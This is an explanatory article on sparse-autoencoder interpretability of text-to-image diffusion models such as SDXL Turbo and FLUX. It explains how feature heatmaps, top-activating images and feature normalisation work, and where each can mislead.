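# Visualising what a learned feature responds to in an image generator: heatmaps, top-activating images and empty-prompt images

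## What a learned feature in an image generator is

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates a picture from a written prompt. It computes many intermediate numbers along the way, and hardly any of them stands for something a person could name on its own. Since 2024 researchers have trained a second, much smaller network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite those numbers as combinations of a few thousand recurring patterns. Each pattern, called a feature, is a direction in the model's internal activity and has some strength at each place in the image. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers mostly look at three kinds of picture: a heatmap of where the feature is active, the images on which it is most active, and an image generated from an empty prompt with that one feature switched on. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used all three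 on SDXL Turbo, an openly available image generator.

### Diffusion, prompts and guidance

SDXL Turbo is a diffusion model, a network trained to estimate the random noise mixed into images. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise, and the network estimates which part of it to remove. Removing that part leaves a cleaner version that can go through the network again. Each pass is called a denoising step. Most current models work on a compressed grid instead of pixels. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, SDXL Turbo uses a grid of 64 by 64 positions, and a separate decoder turns the finished grid into a picture.

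A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment, which enter the network through cross-attention layers. In these layers, the network compares each image position with every text vector and adds a weighted mixture of the vectors to that position, so a position near the top of a landscape may take much from "sky" and little from "dog". Self-attention layers apply the same operation among the image positions, which is how the left half of a face comes to match the right half.

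Many diffusion models follow a prompt only loosely by default, and the usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. With guidance on, as *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) sets out, the denoising network runs both with the prompt and without it. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two noise estimates:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}}), \quad w > 1$$

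When researchers switch on a feature by hand equally in both runs, the change largely drops out of the difference, so the factor $w$ does not magnify it. Surkov and colleagues had this problem with SDXL, the slower model from which SDXL Turbo derives. When they added a tiger-texture feature to both runs, no tiger texture appeared, even at twice the strength that was enough when they added it to the prompted run alone. Adding the feature to the prompted run and subtracting it from the other worked best. SDXL Turbo uses no guidance in its default settings, so the problem does not arise there.

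### The four blocks of SDXL Turbo

Stability AI made SDXL Turbo by distillation, which here means training a model to generate images in one to four steps instead of the twenty or more that SDXL needs. The one-step setting suits interpretability work because each image comes from a single pass and so has only one set of intermediate results.

The denoising network is a U-net. Its first half shrinks the grid in stages, a bottleneck processes the smallest version, and the second half enlarges it. The network has 11 transformer blocks along this path, which are groups of layers that pass information between image positions and bring in information from the prompt. Each block is named for its location. For example, down.2.1 is on the shrinking path, mid.0 is in the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 are at the start of the enlarging path. The numbers identify the stage and the block within it,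 counting from zero.

Surkov and colleagues trained dictionaries for only these four blocks. To choose them, they generated images for five prompts (such as a cartoon dog with a ball, an astronaut riding a pig on the moon, and frogs in a subway car), then regenerated the images with the contribution of each of the 11 blocks switched off in turn. Without down.2.1, the whole composition changed, including the size, orientation and framing of objects. Without up.0.1, the images lost most of their colour and texture. Hobbyists who work with SDXL already called these two the "composition" block and the "style" block. Without up.0.0, the images lost local detail but mostly kept their layout. Switching off mid.0 also changed the images, but in ways that were hard to describe.

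This was a judgement by eye on five prompts, so it supports little more than a rough ranking of the blocks. It also limits any work that builds on it, because the four dictionaries don't cover what the other seven blocks contribute to an image.

A block does not replace the vectors that reach it. It adds something to them. Write $D^{\text{in}}_{ij}$ for the vector at row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid when it enters the block, and $D^{\text{out}}_{ij}$ for the vector when it leaves. The block's update is the difference:

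$$\Delta D_{ij} = D^{\text{out}}_{ij} - D^{\text{in}}_{ij}$$

The grid has 16 by 16 positions at all four blocks, and each update is a vector of 1,280 numbers. One image yields 256 update vectors per block, each corresponding to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the final picture. Surkov and colleagues encoded the update rather than the full vector $D^{\text{out}}$ because they wanted to know what each block does, and the full vector also contains everything that earlier layers added.

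### Why not single neurons

Each of the four blocks contains 51,200 neurons, the hidden units of its fully connected layers. It is hard to study a block by collecting the images that excite each neuron, because many neurons in many networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) cites a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

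The standard explanation is superposition. A network with 1,280 numbers per position could represent only 1,280 concepts if it reserved one number for each. It can represent far more if it gives each concept a direction instead and the directions can overlap a little. Surkov and colleagues cite a mathematical result that guarantees at least $\exp(d\epsilon^2/8)$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions with no two overlapping by more than $\epsilon$. For $d = 1{,}280$ and an overlap of 0.25, that is about 22,000 directions. Concepts interfere with each other when many are present at once, but the interference stays low because any one input involves few of them. For example, very little of what a network has learned about the world is relevant to the name "Michael Jordan". On this account, a neuron looks muddled because it overlaps with many of these directions, and the remedy is to recover the directions.

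In October 2026, Nick Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its classic examples. Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a language model's neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Shone and Dunlap's evidence comes from language models, and Cammarata's from language models and image classifiers, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to image generators.

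### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an update

An SAE takes one update vector, $h$, and tries to rebuild it from a small number of entries in a long learned list called the dictionary. Each entry is a feature vector $\mathbf{f}_\rho$, a unit vector in the same 1,280-dimensional space as $h$, where $\rho$ is the feature's number. Surkov and colleagues gave each of the four blocks a dictionary of 5,120 entries, four times the number of dimensions in $h$, for a total of 20,480 features.

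The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is present:

$$s = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W^{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}})\big)$$

The formula first subtracts a learned vector $b_{\text{pre}}$, which captures what nearly all updates have in common. The matrix $W^{\text{enc}}$ then produces 5,120 scores, one per feature, and $b_{\text{act}}$ shifts each score by a learned amount. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero, so at most $k$ scores are nonzero. The remaining numbers in $s$ are the activations.

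The second half, the decoder, adds the chosen feature vectors together, each multiplied by its activation, and puts the common part back:

$$h' = W^{\text{dec}} s + b_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{\rho} s_\rho \mathbf{f}_\rho + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The columns of $W^{\text{dec}}$ are the feature vectors, so they are also called decoder directions. Every column has length one, so a feature with an activation of 5 adds a vector of length 5 to the rebuilt update.

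This made-up example shows the procedure with three numbers instead of 1,280. Let the update be $h = (4.4, 4.7, 2)$ and the common part be $b_{\text{pre}} = (1, 1, 0)$. Subtracting the common part leaves a remainder of $(3.4, 3.7, 2)$ to explain. The dictionary has five features, and $k = 2$. To keep the arithmetic simple, each feature's score is the dot product of its vector with the remainder.

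| Feature | Feature vector | Score | Activation after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.44 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.62 | 0 |

The decoder returns $5\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 2\,\mathbf{f}_3 + b_{\text{pre}} = (4, 5, 2)$, which is close to the original but not equal to it. The missing part, $(0.4, -0.3, 0)$, is half a unit of feature 2, which the TopK rule discarded. If feature 1 stood for fur and feature 3 for backlighting, a researcher would describe this position as "strong fur, some backlighting" and would not know that feature 2 was also weakly present.

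Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to reduce the squared error $\|h - h'\|^2$ over a large collection of updates. The features are whatever directions help reduce this error, so nobody chooses the concepts in advance. To collect the updates, Surkov and colleagues ran SDXL Turbo in its one-step setting on 1.5 million prompts from LAION-COCO, a public set of machine-written image captions. At 256 positions per image, this gave 384 million vectors for each block.

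Such training can produce dead features, entries that the encoder never selects and that training therefore never improves. Surkov and colleagues counted a feature as dead once it had stayed at zero for 10 million training examples. They added a second term to the loss, weighted at 1/32, which uses the 256 most promising dead features to make a separate reconstruction, so that these features also receive a training signal. After training, they found no dead features in any of the four blocks.

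Each block has its own SAE, and that SAE treats all 256 positions alike, one at a time. Running the encoder over the whole grid gives, for each feature $\rho$, a 16 by 16 table of activations. This is the feature map $S^\rho$, with entries $S^\rho_{ij}$, and with it the block's update takes the form

$$\Delta D_{ij} \approx \sum_{\rho=1}^{5120} S^\rho_{ij}\, \mathbf{f}_\rho$$

where nearly all the terms are zero. (This shorthand, from Surkov and colleagues, leaves out $b_{\text{pre}}$, which is the same at every position of every image.) The two symbols do different work. $S^\rho$ belongs to one image and records where the feature is present, while $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ belongs to the dictionary and never changes. Heatmaps and rankings of images draw on the first. An image from an empty prompt depends mainly on the second.

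### How many features per position

The choice of $k$ matters more to the published pictures than one might guess. A small $k$ forces each position into a short description that a person can take in. A large $k$ rebuilds the update more faithfully out of more pieces. Surkov and colleagues measured the fidelity as explained variance, the share of the variation in a block's updates that the reconstruction captures. With 5,120 features per dictionary they obtained:

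| Block | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 67.8% | 73.7% | 78.8% |
| mid.0 | 50.8% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| up.0.0 | 57.2% | 64.2% | 70.6% |
| up.0.1 | 59.5% | 67.1% | 74.2% |

Fidelity keeps rising as $k$ grows, so it can't by itself determine which $k$ to use. Surkov and colleagues first chose $k = 10$ as a compromise. They later trained dictionaries with $k = 160$, which they consider their best and used for their image-editing benchmark. According to the captions, however, their feature pictures come from the earlier $k = 10$ dictionaries. Features with the same number in the two sets of dictionaries, such as feature 4977, have no particular relation to each other, so the benchmark scores are not evidence of the quality of the features in the pictures.

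At $k = 10$, the dictionary does not capture between 26% and 41% of the variation in the updates, depending on the block. To test the effect on images, Surkov and colleagues replaced a block's update with its reconstruction and let generation finish. The images were recognisably the same, with small deviations. The average pixel changed by 65 for down.2.1 and by 40 for up.0.1, out of a maximum of 765 (the summed difference over the three colour channels). They considered these errors large enough to avoid, so when they strengthen or weaken a feature, they add or subtract its vector directly in the original update instead of passing the update through the SAE.

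The dictionaries also work outside the setting they were trained in. When Surkov and colleagues applied the $k = 160$ versions without retraining to SDXL Turbo running four steps and to SDXL running twenty, explained variance stayed high.

### FLUX and the need to normalise

FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs, is a transformer with no U-net. Its layers are similar to one another and work on a grid of constant size, processing image positions and prompt vectors together, so it has no bottleneck and no obvious "composition block". Surkov and colleagues chose layer 18, where activity was unusually large and interventions had a strong effect, and trained an SAE on that layer's updates. They used 64 by 64 positions per image, 3,072 numbers per position, 12,288 features and $k = 20$. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion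 Models with Dictionary Learning*, also concentrated on layer 18, but they generated smaller images, of 256 by 256 pixels, and encoded the full vector instead of the update. Their first dictionaries were nearly useless as dictionaries, with more than 99% of the features dead and fewer than a thousand alive, even though the reconstructions could capture over 60% of the variance. When they normalised the input by rotating it to its main axes of variation and scaling every axis to equal spread, the dead share fell below 30%.

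Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why a change to the input can matter so much. A feature's score splits into a constant part, which depends on the average input $\mu$, and a part that varies with the particular input $x$:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot x = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mu + \mathbf{w} \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the feature's row in the encoder matrix. When a few of the numbers in $x$ are always large, the constant part is much larger than the varying part. Features that point against the average then score below zero on every input, so they are dead before training begins. The bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ can in principle learn to cancel the average, but it learns too slowly when the offset is large. Subtracting the average beforehand prevented these dead features in every model that Simon and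 colleagues tested. Features can still be dead after the subtraction if nearly all the variation lies along a handful of directions, because only features near those directions ever score among the top $k$. The remedy is to equalise the spread across directions, as Shabalin and colleagues did. This second cause fits FLUX well, since most of the variance at the layers they studied lies in the first few dozen directions. The first cause may apply too, since they suspected a link to dimensions with outlying values and found that standardising each number by its own mean and spread, with no rotation, worked about as well.

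Other diffusion transformers have the same weakness. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, trained 150 SAEs on two of them, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and found that centring the input generally raised the share of features in use. One SAE trained without centring reconstructed its input almost perfectly, with an explained variance of 0.9997, while using 1.5% of its features. Xu and colleagues characterised a feature by its images only if it was active on at least 64 different images, and 0.5% of the features they sampled from this SAE met that minimum.

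## Drawing and reading a heatmap of where a feature is active

A heatmap overlays one feature's activations on the generated image in colour, so that a viewer can see where the feature was active. At $k = 10$, an image has at most 2,560 nonzero activations per block, ten at each of 256 positions. The dictionary has 5,120 features, so at least half of them are inactive everywhere in any given image and would have a blank heatmap. Surkov and colleagues begin each row of their main feature figure with a heatmap, and SAEPaint, the app they released, draws heatmaps for any prompt.

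### From a block's update to a coloured overlay

The app works through these steps:

1. It generates an image and stores the vectors that enter and leave each block.
2. It subtracts what entered from what left, which gives the block's update at every position. With guidance on, the app keeps the update from the run with the prompt.
3. The SAE's encoder turns each update vector into 5,120 activations, at most $k$ of them nonzero.
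4. The app averages every feature's activations over the grid and lists the 40 features with the highest averages. The user selects one, and the app takes its feature map of 16 by 16 numbers.
5. It enlarges the map by copying each number into a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 512 by 512 pixels, the size of the image. FLUX has 64 by 64 positions and the app's FLUX images measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so each square there is 16 pixels wide.
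6. It rescales the numbers, converts them to colours and lays the result over the image at 60% opacity.

The calculation does not use the pixels of the finished image. The enlargement copies values without smoothing them, so the squares stay visible. A smoothed version would look better, but its soft outline would suggest more precision than a 16 by 16 grid has.

The rescaling in the last step matters most for how a heatmap looks. The app uses the smallest and largest activation of the feature in this one image:

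$$\tilde{S}_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij} - \min S}{\max S - \min S}$$

The result always runs from 0 to 1. The palette goes from blue through green and yellow to red, and the app makes the lowest value fully transparent. For most features the lowest value is zero, so the image shows through wherever the feature is inactive.

This formula is misleading for features that are active at every position. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) reports features in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model, that were active almost evenly across an image and seemed to represent its style or setting. Suppose the activations of one such feature range from 4.0 to 4.4. The formula stretches that small range over the whole palette, so a nearly uniform map shows strong contrasts between blue and red. The position at 4.0 becomes transparent, as if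 the feature were absent there.

### Equal colours, unequal strengths

Here are two made-up feature maps on a grid of 3 by 3 positions:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 10 \\ 0 & 10 & 20 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Map A peaks at 2 and map B at 20. After rescaling they become:

$$\tilde{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \tilde{B} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

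Both heatmaps have a red cell in the same place with three green cells around it. The only visible difference is a blue cell in the top row of B. That cell has an activation of 2, the same value that is red in A. The colours don't show that the red cell in B represents an addition to the update ten times as large as the red cell in A does.

Heatmaps are meant to show location, so it makes sense to scale each image separately. On a common scale, map A would be almost invisible. The peak activation should be printed beside the heatmap, together with a typical value for that feature. Surkov and colleagues already compute a suitable value for a different purpose. They average each feature's activation over the positions where it is active, using 50,000 images. A caption such as "peak 2, feature average 11" would show that the feature was barely present. The caption should also give the block,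 the denoising step and, if it is above zero, the minimum activation. When a figure shows several images for one feature, a shared colour scale makes them comparable without captions.

Rescaling can distort measurements as well as pictures. Tinaz and colleagues rescaled each map to the range from 0 to 1 and counted positions above 0.1 as active. An activation of 0.3 therefore counts in a map that peaks at 2, while an activation of 1.9 does not count in a map that peaks at 20.

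### What a coloured cell means

A coloured cell means that the block's update at that position had a component along the feature's direction and the feature was among the $k$ highest-scoring ones there. The pixels in the cell often depict the feature, but they don't have to. Each of the four blocks contains ten layers with self-attention, so by the end of the block the update at one position can depend on content from anywhere in the image.

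Some features that Surkov and colleagues describe respond to more than the part of the image where they are active. They prompted the model for a film-like picture of a sloth as a professor, dressed in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, and looked at the most active features in each block. Feature 5102 of mid.0 traced the left border of the main object. Nothing inside a single square of 32 by 32 pixels determines whether it lies on that border, so the information must have come from neighbouring positions. Feature 2881 of down.2.1 was active on the suit, but the images that activate it most show costumed characters in festive scenes. The rest of the party apparently helped activate it, though a viewer who saw only the heatmap would call it a suit feature.

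A heatmap also can't distinguish two properties that occupy the same place. Tinaz and colleagues often found several features active on the same region, such as the food in a bowl. They suggest that one might stand for food and another for roundness. Both would produce the same heatmap on that image, so a reader would need images of round things that are not food to tell them apart.

Because the dictionary encodes updates, its heatmaps can also miss content that is already present. If an earlier block has already written "fur" into a position, a later block may not write it again, and the later block's heatmap for a fur feature would then be blank on a furry animal. A dictionary for the full vector, like the one Shabalin and colleagues trained on FLUX, would not have this gap, because its heatmaps show what is present rather than what a block adds. Neither kind of heatmap can establish that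 the feature changes the pixels under the coloured cells, which requires changing the feature and observing the effect.

### Why a blank cell need not mean absence

TopK can remove a feature from a position where its score is positive. Suppose a feature scores 3 at two neighbouring positions, and $k = 10$. At the first position, six other features score higher, so the feature keeps its activation of 3 and the cell is coloured. At the second, ten other features score higher, so the feature is removed and the cell is blank. Features are most likely to be lost this way in crowded parts of an image, where many things overlap.

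Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how fragile activations near the cutoff are in language models. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, they took features active on a text, paraphrased the text, and checked whether the features were still active. In a dictionary for GPT-2, the features closest to the cutoff became inactive in 94.1% of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%. One feature held the last of 128 places by a margin of 0.022. After a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content, it fell to rank 155 and its activation became zero.

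A larger $k$ does not solve this. When Huang and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the reconstructions improved, but the chance that a rarely active feature survived a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497 on average. The extra places went to features with similar scores, and small changes in the input reordered them. Dictionary size made little difference. They also tried training features to keep their scores above those of their nearest competitors. On texts not used to develop the method, this raised survival from 0.467 to 0.555 in GPT-2 but made almost no difference in Gemma 2.

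These figures come from text and don't measure how often cells go blank in image generators, but the selection rule is the same, so the same mechanism should apply. Isolated holes and ragged edges in a weakly active region of a heatmap are therefore suspect. A researcher can check them by looking at the feature's score before TopK is applied. A high score in a blank cell means that other features scored higher, and a score at or below zero means that the encoder did not detect the feature there.

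Some dictionaries use a looser rule called BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features over many positions instead of the number at each one, so a crowded position can have more active features than a plain one. The interpretability company Goodfire describes a dictionary of this type in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025). It was made for SDXL Turbo's down.2.1 block and has 10,240 features, with an average of 10 active per position. In this dictionary's heatmaps, whether a cell is blank depends less on how many other features respond at that position than it would under a fixed limit per position.

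### Features that track position

Some features respond to location in the image, whatever the image contains. In Goodfire's dictionary, feature 770 is active only in the four corners of images, and feature 6214 only along the top border. Surkov and colleagues found that feature 473 of mid.0 was mostly active on the image border, and feature 1604 of up.0.0 on the right part of the image. They also found features that respond to a location within an object. Feature 4755 of mid.0 was active on the bottom right part of faces, and feature 4235 on the left part of faces, including those of animals.

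A single heatmap can make a top-border feature look like a sky feature, because on a landscape it colours a strip of blue sky. Images without sky expose the mistake. The top-border feature would still be active along the top of a kitchen or a close-up of a plate, where a sky feature should be inactive. Goodfire warns that the pictures and automatic labels for such features are often uninterpretable or misleading, because a picture cannot easily show an abstract boundary. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* includes a numerical check, the share of each feature's activation that falls on border positions. The paper's grid has 8 by 8 positions, 28 of them on the border, so a feature with no preference for any position would have a share of about 44%.

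SDXL Turbo receives no explicit code for the location of each grid position, so it is not obvious that it should have such features. To check whether its activity contains this information anyway, Surkov and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers based on weighted sums of a vector's numbers, to recover the row and column from the vector that enters each block. On data not used for training, the probes' accuracy was 97.9% for down.2.1, 98.5% for mid.0, 99.4% for up.0.0 and 95.6% for up.0.1. The model evidently computes position itself. However, the probes used the input to each block, while the SAE encodes what the block adds, so the result shows that each block has access to position but not how much of that information the block adds.

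Tinaz and colleagues suspect instead that the corner and edge features they saw in Stable Diffusion 1.4 are artefacts of training the SAE. Training pushes the SAE to describe every position with $k$ features. When a position has too little content to need that many, they suggest, the SAE may fill the remaining places with meaningless directions that slightly reduce the error. If so, TopK would hide real content at crowded positions and add spurious activity at plain ones. For SDXL Turbo, the probe results favour Goodfire's reading that the features reflect the model's own positional grid, though they don't rule out that some of the features are also artefacts of training.

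Position features can also interfere with summarising an image. Goodfire groups the features of each image into a few larger units according to where they are active together, which yields units such as "galloping horse" and "grassy field". Position features tended to form separate units that appeared as stripes along the borders. Goodfire now leaves these features out when it computes the groups and adds them back afterwards, with no noticeable effect on the output image.

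In the FLUX version of their app, Surkov and colleagues set a hard-coded list of 20 of the 12,288 features to zero. Their paper does not explain the choice. Perhaps these features have high averages on almost every prompt and would otherwise fill the list of 40 that the app offers, but this is a guess. The app removes the 20 features after the encoder has run, so they can still take up some of the 20 places at each position. One of them can displace another feature and leave a blank cell, and the user cannot see which feature took the place.

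### Which denoising step to draw

In its one-step setting, SDXL Turbo produces one map per feature and image. A model that takes 20 or 50 steps produces one for every step, so whoever draws the heatmap has to choose which to show. SAEPaint has a slider for this.

The choice of step would matter little if features hardly changed between steps. Surkov and colleagues tested this by applying their $k = 160$ dictionaries to generation in several steps and measuring the cosine similarity between the activations at each step and those at the step before. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of activations are proportional and 0 when they have no active feature in common. The set of active features settled quickly and then overlapped strongly from one step to the next for most of the run. This supports using a heatmap from one late step to represent neighbouring steps. It gives weaker support for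 using one heatmap to represent the whole run, because small changes between neighbouring steps can add up over twenty steps. Cosine similarity also ignores overall strength. If every activation fell by half, the similarity would still be 1, and a heatmap with its own colour scale for each image would hide the drop too.

Tinaz and colleagues asked how early the features show where things will be in the image. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps and trained separate dictionaries for the first, the middle and the last step. To name the features, they generated images for 40,000 prompts and used image-recognition software to outline the objects in each. They named a feature after an object if the feature's map matched the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

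They then used the names to predict where objects would appear in images generated from 5,000 new prompts. At each position, they looked up the names of the most active features. If the names were close enough in meaning to a noun in the prompt, they marked the position as belonging to that noun. They compared the marked region with the object's outline in the finished image, and left out nouns whose objects the software did not find in the image.

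At the first step, the predictions from the bottleneck block had an average IoU of about 0.26. Two regions of equal size with that score share about 41% of their area, so the features give a rough location but no usable outline. They give this location when the model's own estimate of the finished image still contains nothing recognisable. The rough layout was also readable from the run with an empty prompt. That run's only other input is the starting noise, so the noise must already determine part of the layout.

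Accuracy had almost levelled off by the middle step. This is partly an artefact, since the software's outlines were often less accurate than the late predictions. Detail continued to develop after the layout had settled. In one image of a church, the region for "church" covered the whole building at the middle step, but by the last step it left out the doors and windows, presumably because they now had their own features.

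An intervention experiment gave the same result about when the layout settles. For ten kinds of object, Tinaz and colleagues strengthened the object's features in one quarter of the image and weakened them elsewhere. When they did this early in the run, the object ended up in the chosen quarter 80% of the time. This fell to 35% when they intervened in the middle of the run and 23% when they intervened at the end, compared with 25% expected by chance.

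A heatmap meant to line up with the finished image is better taken from a step in the middle of the run or later. A map from the first step is useful for studying what was already settled before anything was visible. If an early map misses the object, the feature may be unrelated to the object, or the layout may still have been changing.

Late maps have the sharpest outlines, but they come from dictionaries that capture less of the variance than early ones do. In the block that Tinaz and colleagues studied on the enlarging path, a dictionary with $k = 10$ captured 57.7% of the variance at the first step, 45.3% at the middle step and 44.0% at the last.

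### Dictionaries that follow a feature through the run

Separate dictionaries make it hard to compare steps. A feature in the first-step dictionary of Tinaz and colleagues has no fixed counterpart in their middle-step dictionary, so heatmaps from different steps can't show the same feature developing. When they needed a counterpart, they picked the feature whose object names were closest in meaning. Surkov and colleagues avoid the problem by reusing the one-step dictionary at every step, but that dictionary wasn't trained on partly denoised images. TIDE, a design for diffusion transformers from the 2026 AAAI conference, uses one dictionary for all steps and gives the encoder the current step as an extra input.

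All three approaches produce a new set of activations at every step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) instead encodes the whole run at once, so a feature has a single activation at each position for the entire generation. The method, ReSAE, takes the activity at one grid position from six of the 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each step after the first, it uses a fitted linear formula to predict the activity from the preceding step and keeps only the part the formula fails to predict. The SAE then encodes the first step and the five remainders together.

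The subtraction changes what the features describe. Suppose grass enters a region between the second and third of the six steps and stays there. Grass is then present in the raw activity at four steps, so a dictionary trained on that activity needs a feature that covers all four. After the subtraction, grass appears only where it enters, because the linear formula predicts its presence from then on. For 64% of ReSAE's features, at least three fifths of their effect fell on a single transition between steps, compared with 4% of features learned without the subtraction.

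This makes it possible to tell when a change happened during generation. In one test, the prompt changed partway through, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. The five ReSAE features whose activations changed most gave the correct point in 60% of 1,160 cases, where chance is 25%. The dictionary without the subtraction scored 25%, though it reconstructed the raw activity more faithfully, capturing 58% of the variance against ReSAE's 47%. ReSAE had a smaller advantage over a TIDE-style dictionary on a transformer that generates images from class labels. Using five features, ReSAE located a change of label in 62% of cases and the TIDE-style dictionary in 54%, with chance at 33%.

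ReSAE's maps look like ordinary heatmaps, but their colours show cosine similarity, which measures how closely the activity at a position and step points in the feature's direction at that step. ReSAE gives a feature only one activation per position for the whole run, so there is no separate activation to plot at each step. One feature's map is strongest at the last step, over a necklace and the display bust that holds it, and the images that activate this feature most all show necklaces on busts. The maps involve no TopK selection, so TopK leaves no cells blank, and a coloured cell does not imply that the feature was active there. The colour does not show strength either, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

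### Heatmaps for words in the prompt

An older type of heatmap starts from a word in the prompt instead of a feature. The cross-attention weights that the image positions give to a word such as "dog" form a grid, which software can enlarge and colour like a feature map. Tang and colleagues (2022) introduced these maps for Stable Diffusion under the name DAAM.

A word map needs no dictionary, and its label is the word it was made for, such as "dog". It shows where the model drew on that word but doesn't cover parts of the image that no word mentions. Feature maps can cover those parts. For the sloth prompt, Surkov and colleagues found features in up.0.1 for shadows, illumination and the texture of animal hair, although the prompt contains none of these words.

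## Ranking images by activation and choosing which to show

A heatmap covers one feature in one image. To find out what a feature responds to in general, researchers generate thousands of images, measure how strongly the feature is active in each, and show a few from the upper end of the ranking. Surkov and colleagues rank images by the spatial mean activation, the average of the feature map over all positions:

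$$a_\rho = \frac{1}{wh}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\sum_{j=1}^{w} S^\rho_{ij}$$

The grid has width $w$ and height $h$, both 16 in the four SDXL Turbo blocks, so the sum runs over 256 cells. Activations are never negative, so a single active cell makes $a_\rho$ positive, and the image then counts as an activating image for that feature.

### Captions, starting noise and missing concepts

Surkov and colleagues call the ranked items "dataset examples". The dataset supplies only a caption for each one, which is paired with a sample of starting noise, and SDXL Turbo generates the image that the reader sees. The same caption with different noise gives a different image and a different value of $a_\rho$. With one noise sample per caption, a high rank may be due as much to the noise as to the caption. The image also doesn't always match the caption, so it is better evidence than the caption of what the feature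 responds to.

The captions come from *LAION COCO* (Schuhmann, Köpf and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of 600 million web images with generated captions. Schuhmann and colleagues produced the captions with the captioning model BLIP and two versions of CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a common space. They aimed for the style of an earlier caption set, MS COCO. The captions that Surkov and colleagues print beside their features are short and plain, and many seem to describe shop photographs of items such as brooches, ceiling fans, sneakers, watches and handbags.

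Suppose a feature stands for lighthouses and the collection has none. Sorting by activation still puts some images first, perhaps church towers and factory chimneys, and a reader would conclude that the feature stands for towers. The grid would look normal, and although the activations might be lower than a lighthouse would produce, the reader would have no lighthouse image to compare them with.

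This can happen even though the SAE's training prompts came from the same dataset, because the display collection is much smaller. If a concept occurs in one caption out of 100,000, the 1.5 million training prompts would contain it about 15 times, and each resulting image would supply up to 256 update vectors that show it. A display collection of 50,000 captions would contain it 0.5 times on average, with about a 60% chance of not containing it at all.

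Researchers can use an image generator to make new images that test what a feature responds to, which a photo collection doesn't allow. A researcher who suspects that a feature responds to lighthouses can write prompts for lighthouses, towers and chimneys, generate the images and compare the feature's activations. This only helps with concepts that the researcher thinks of and the model can draw.

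The collection also determines which features have any examples at all. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of language models, drew 300 features at random for the model Pythia but 2,000 for Apertus, aiming for about 250 active features per experimental condition. It also used four text collections, and for one experiment it kept only the features active in all four.

Naming the dataset may not be enough for others to repeat a ranking. The page where Schuhmann and colleagues published LAION-COCO has carried a notice that access is temporarily unavailable at the author's request. Xu and colleagues took their captions from the ReLAION-COCO release. Publishing a list of the captions and noise seeds would let others repeat the ranking.

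### Mean or maximum

Suppose a feature has an activation of 20 in four cells of image A and is inactive in the other 252. In image B it has an activation of 1 in 128 cells. The spatial means are

$$\frac{4 \times 20}{256} \approx 0.31 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{128 \times 1}{256} = 0.5$$

so image B ranks higher, although the feature is twenty times as strong at its peak in image A. Ranking by the largest activation anywhere on the grid puts A first.

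The mean behaves this way because it is a product of two quantities, the share of cells where the feature is active and the average activation in those cells. A researcher could also rank by the second quantity alone. A third image, C, with an activation of 24 in one cell and 1 in forty others, shows how much depends on the rule:

| Image | Mean over all cells | Maximum | Mean over active cells |
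|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 cells at 20 | 0.31 | 20 | **20** |
| B: 128 cells at 1 | **0.50** | 1 | 1 |
| C: 1 cell at 24, 40 cells at 1 | 0.25 | **24** | 1.6 |

Each rule puts a different image first.

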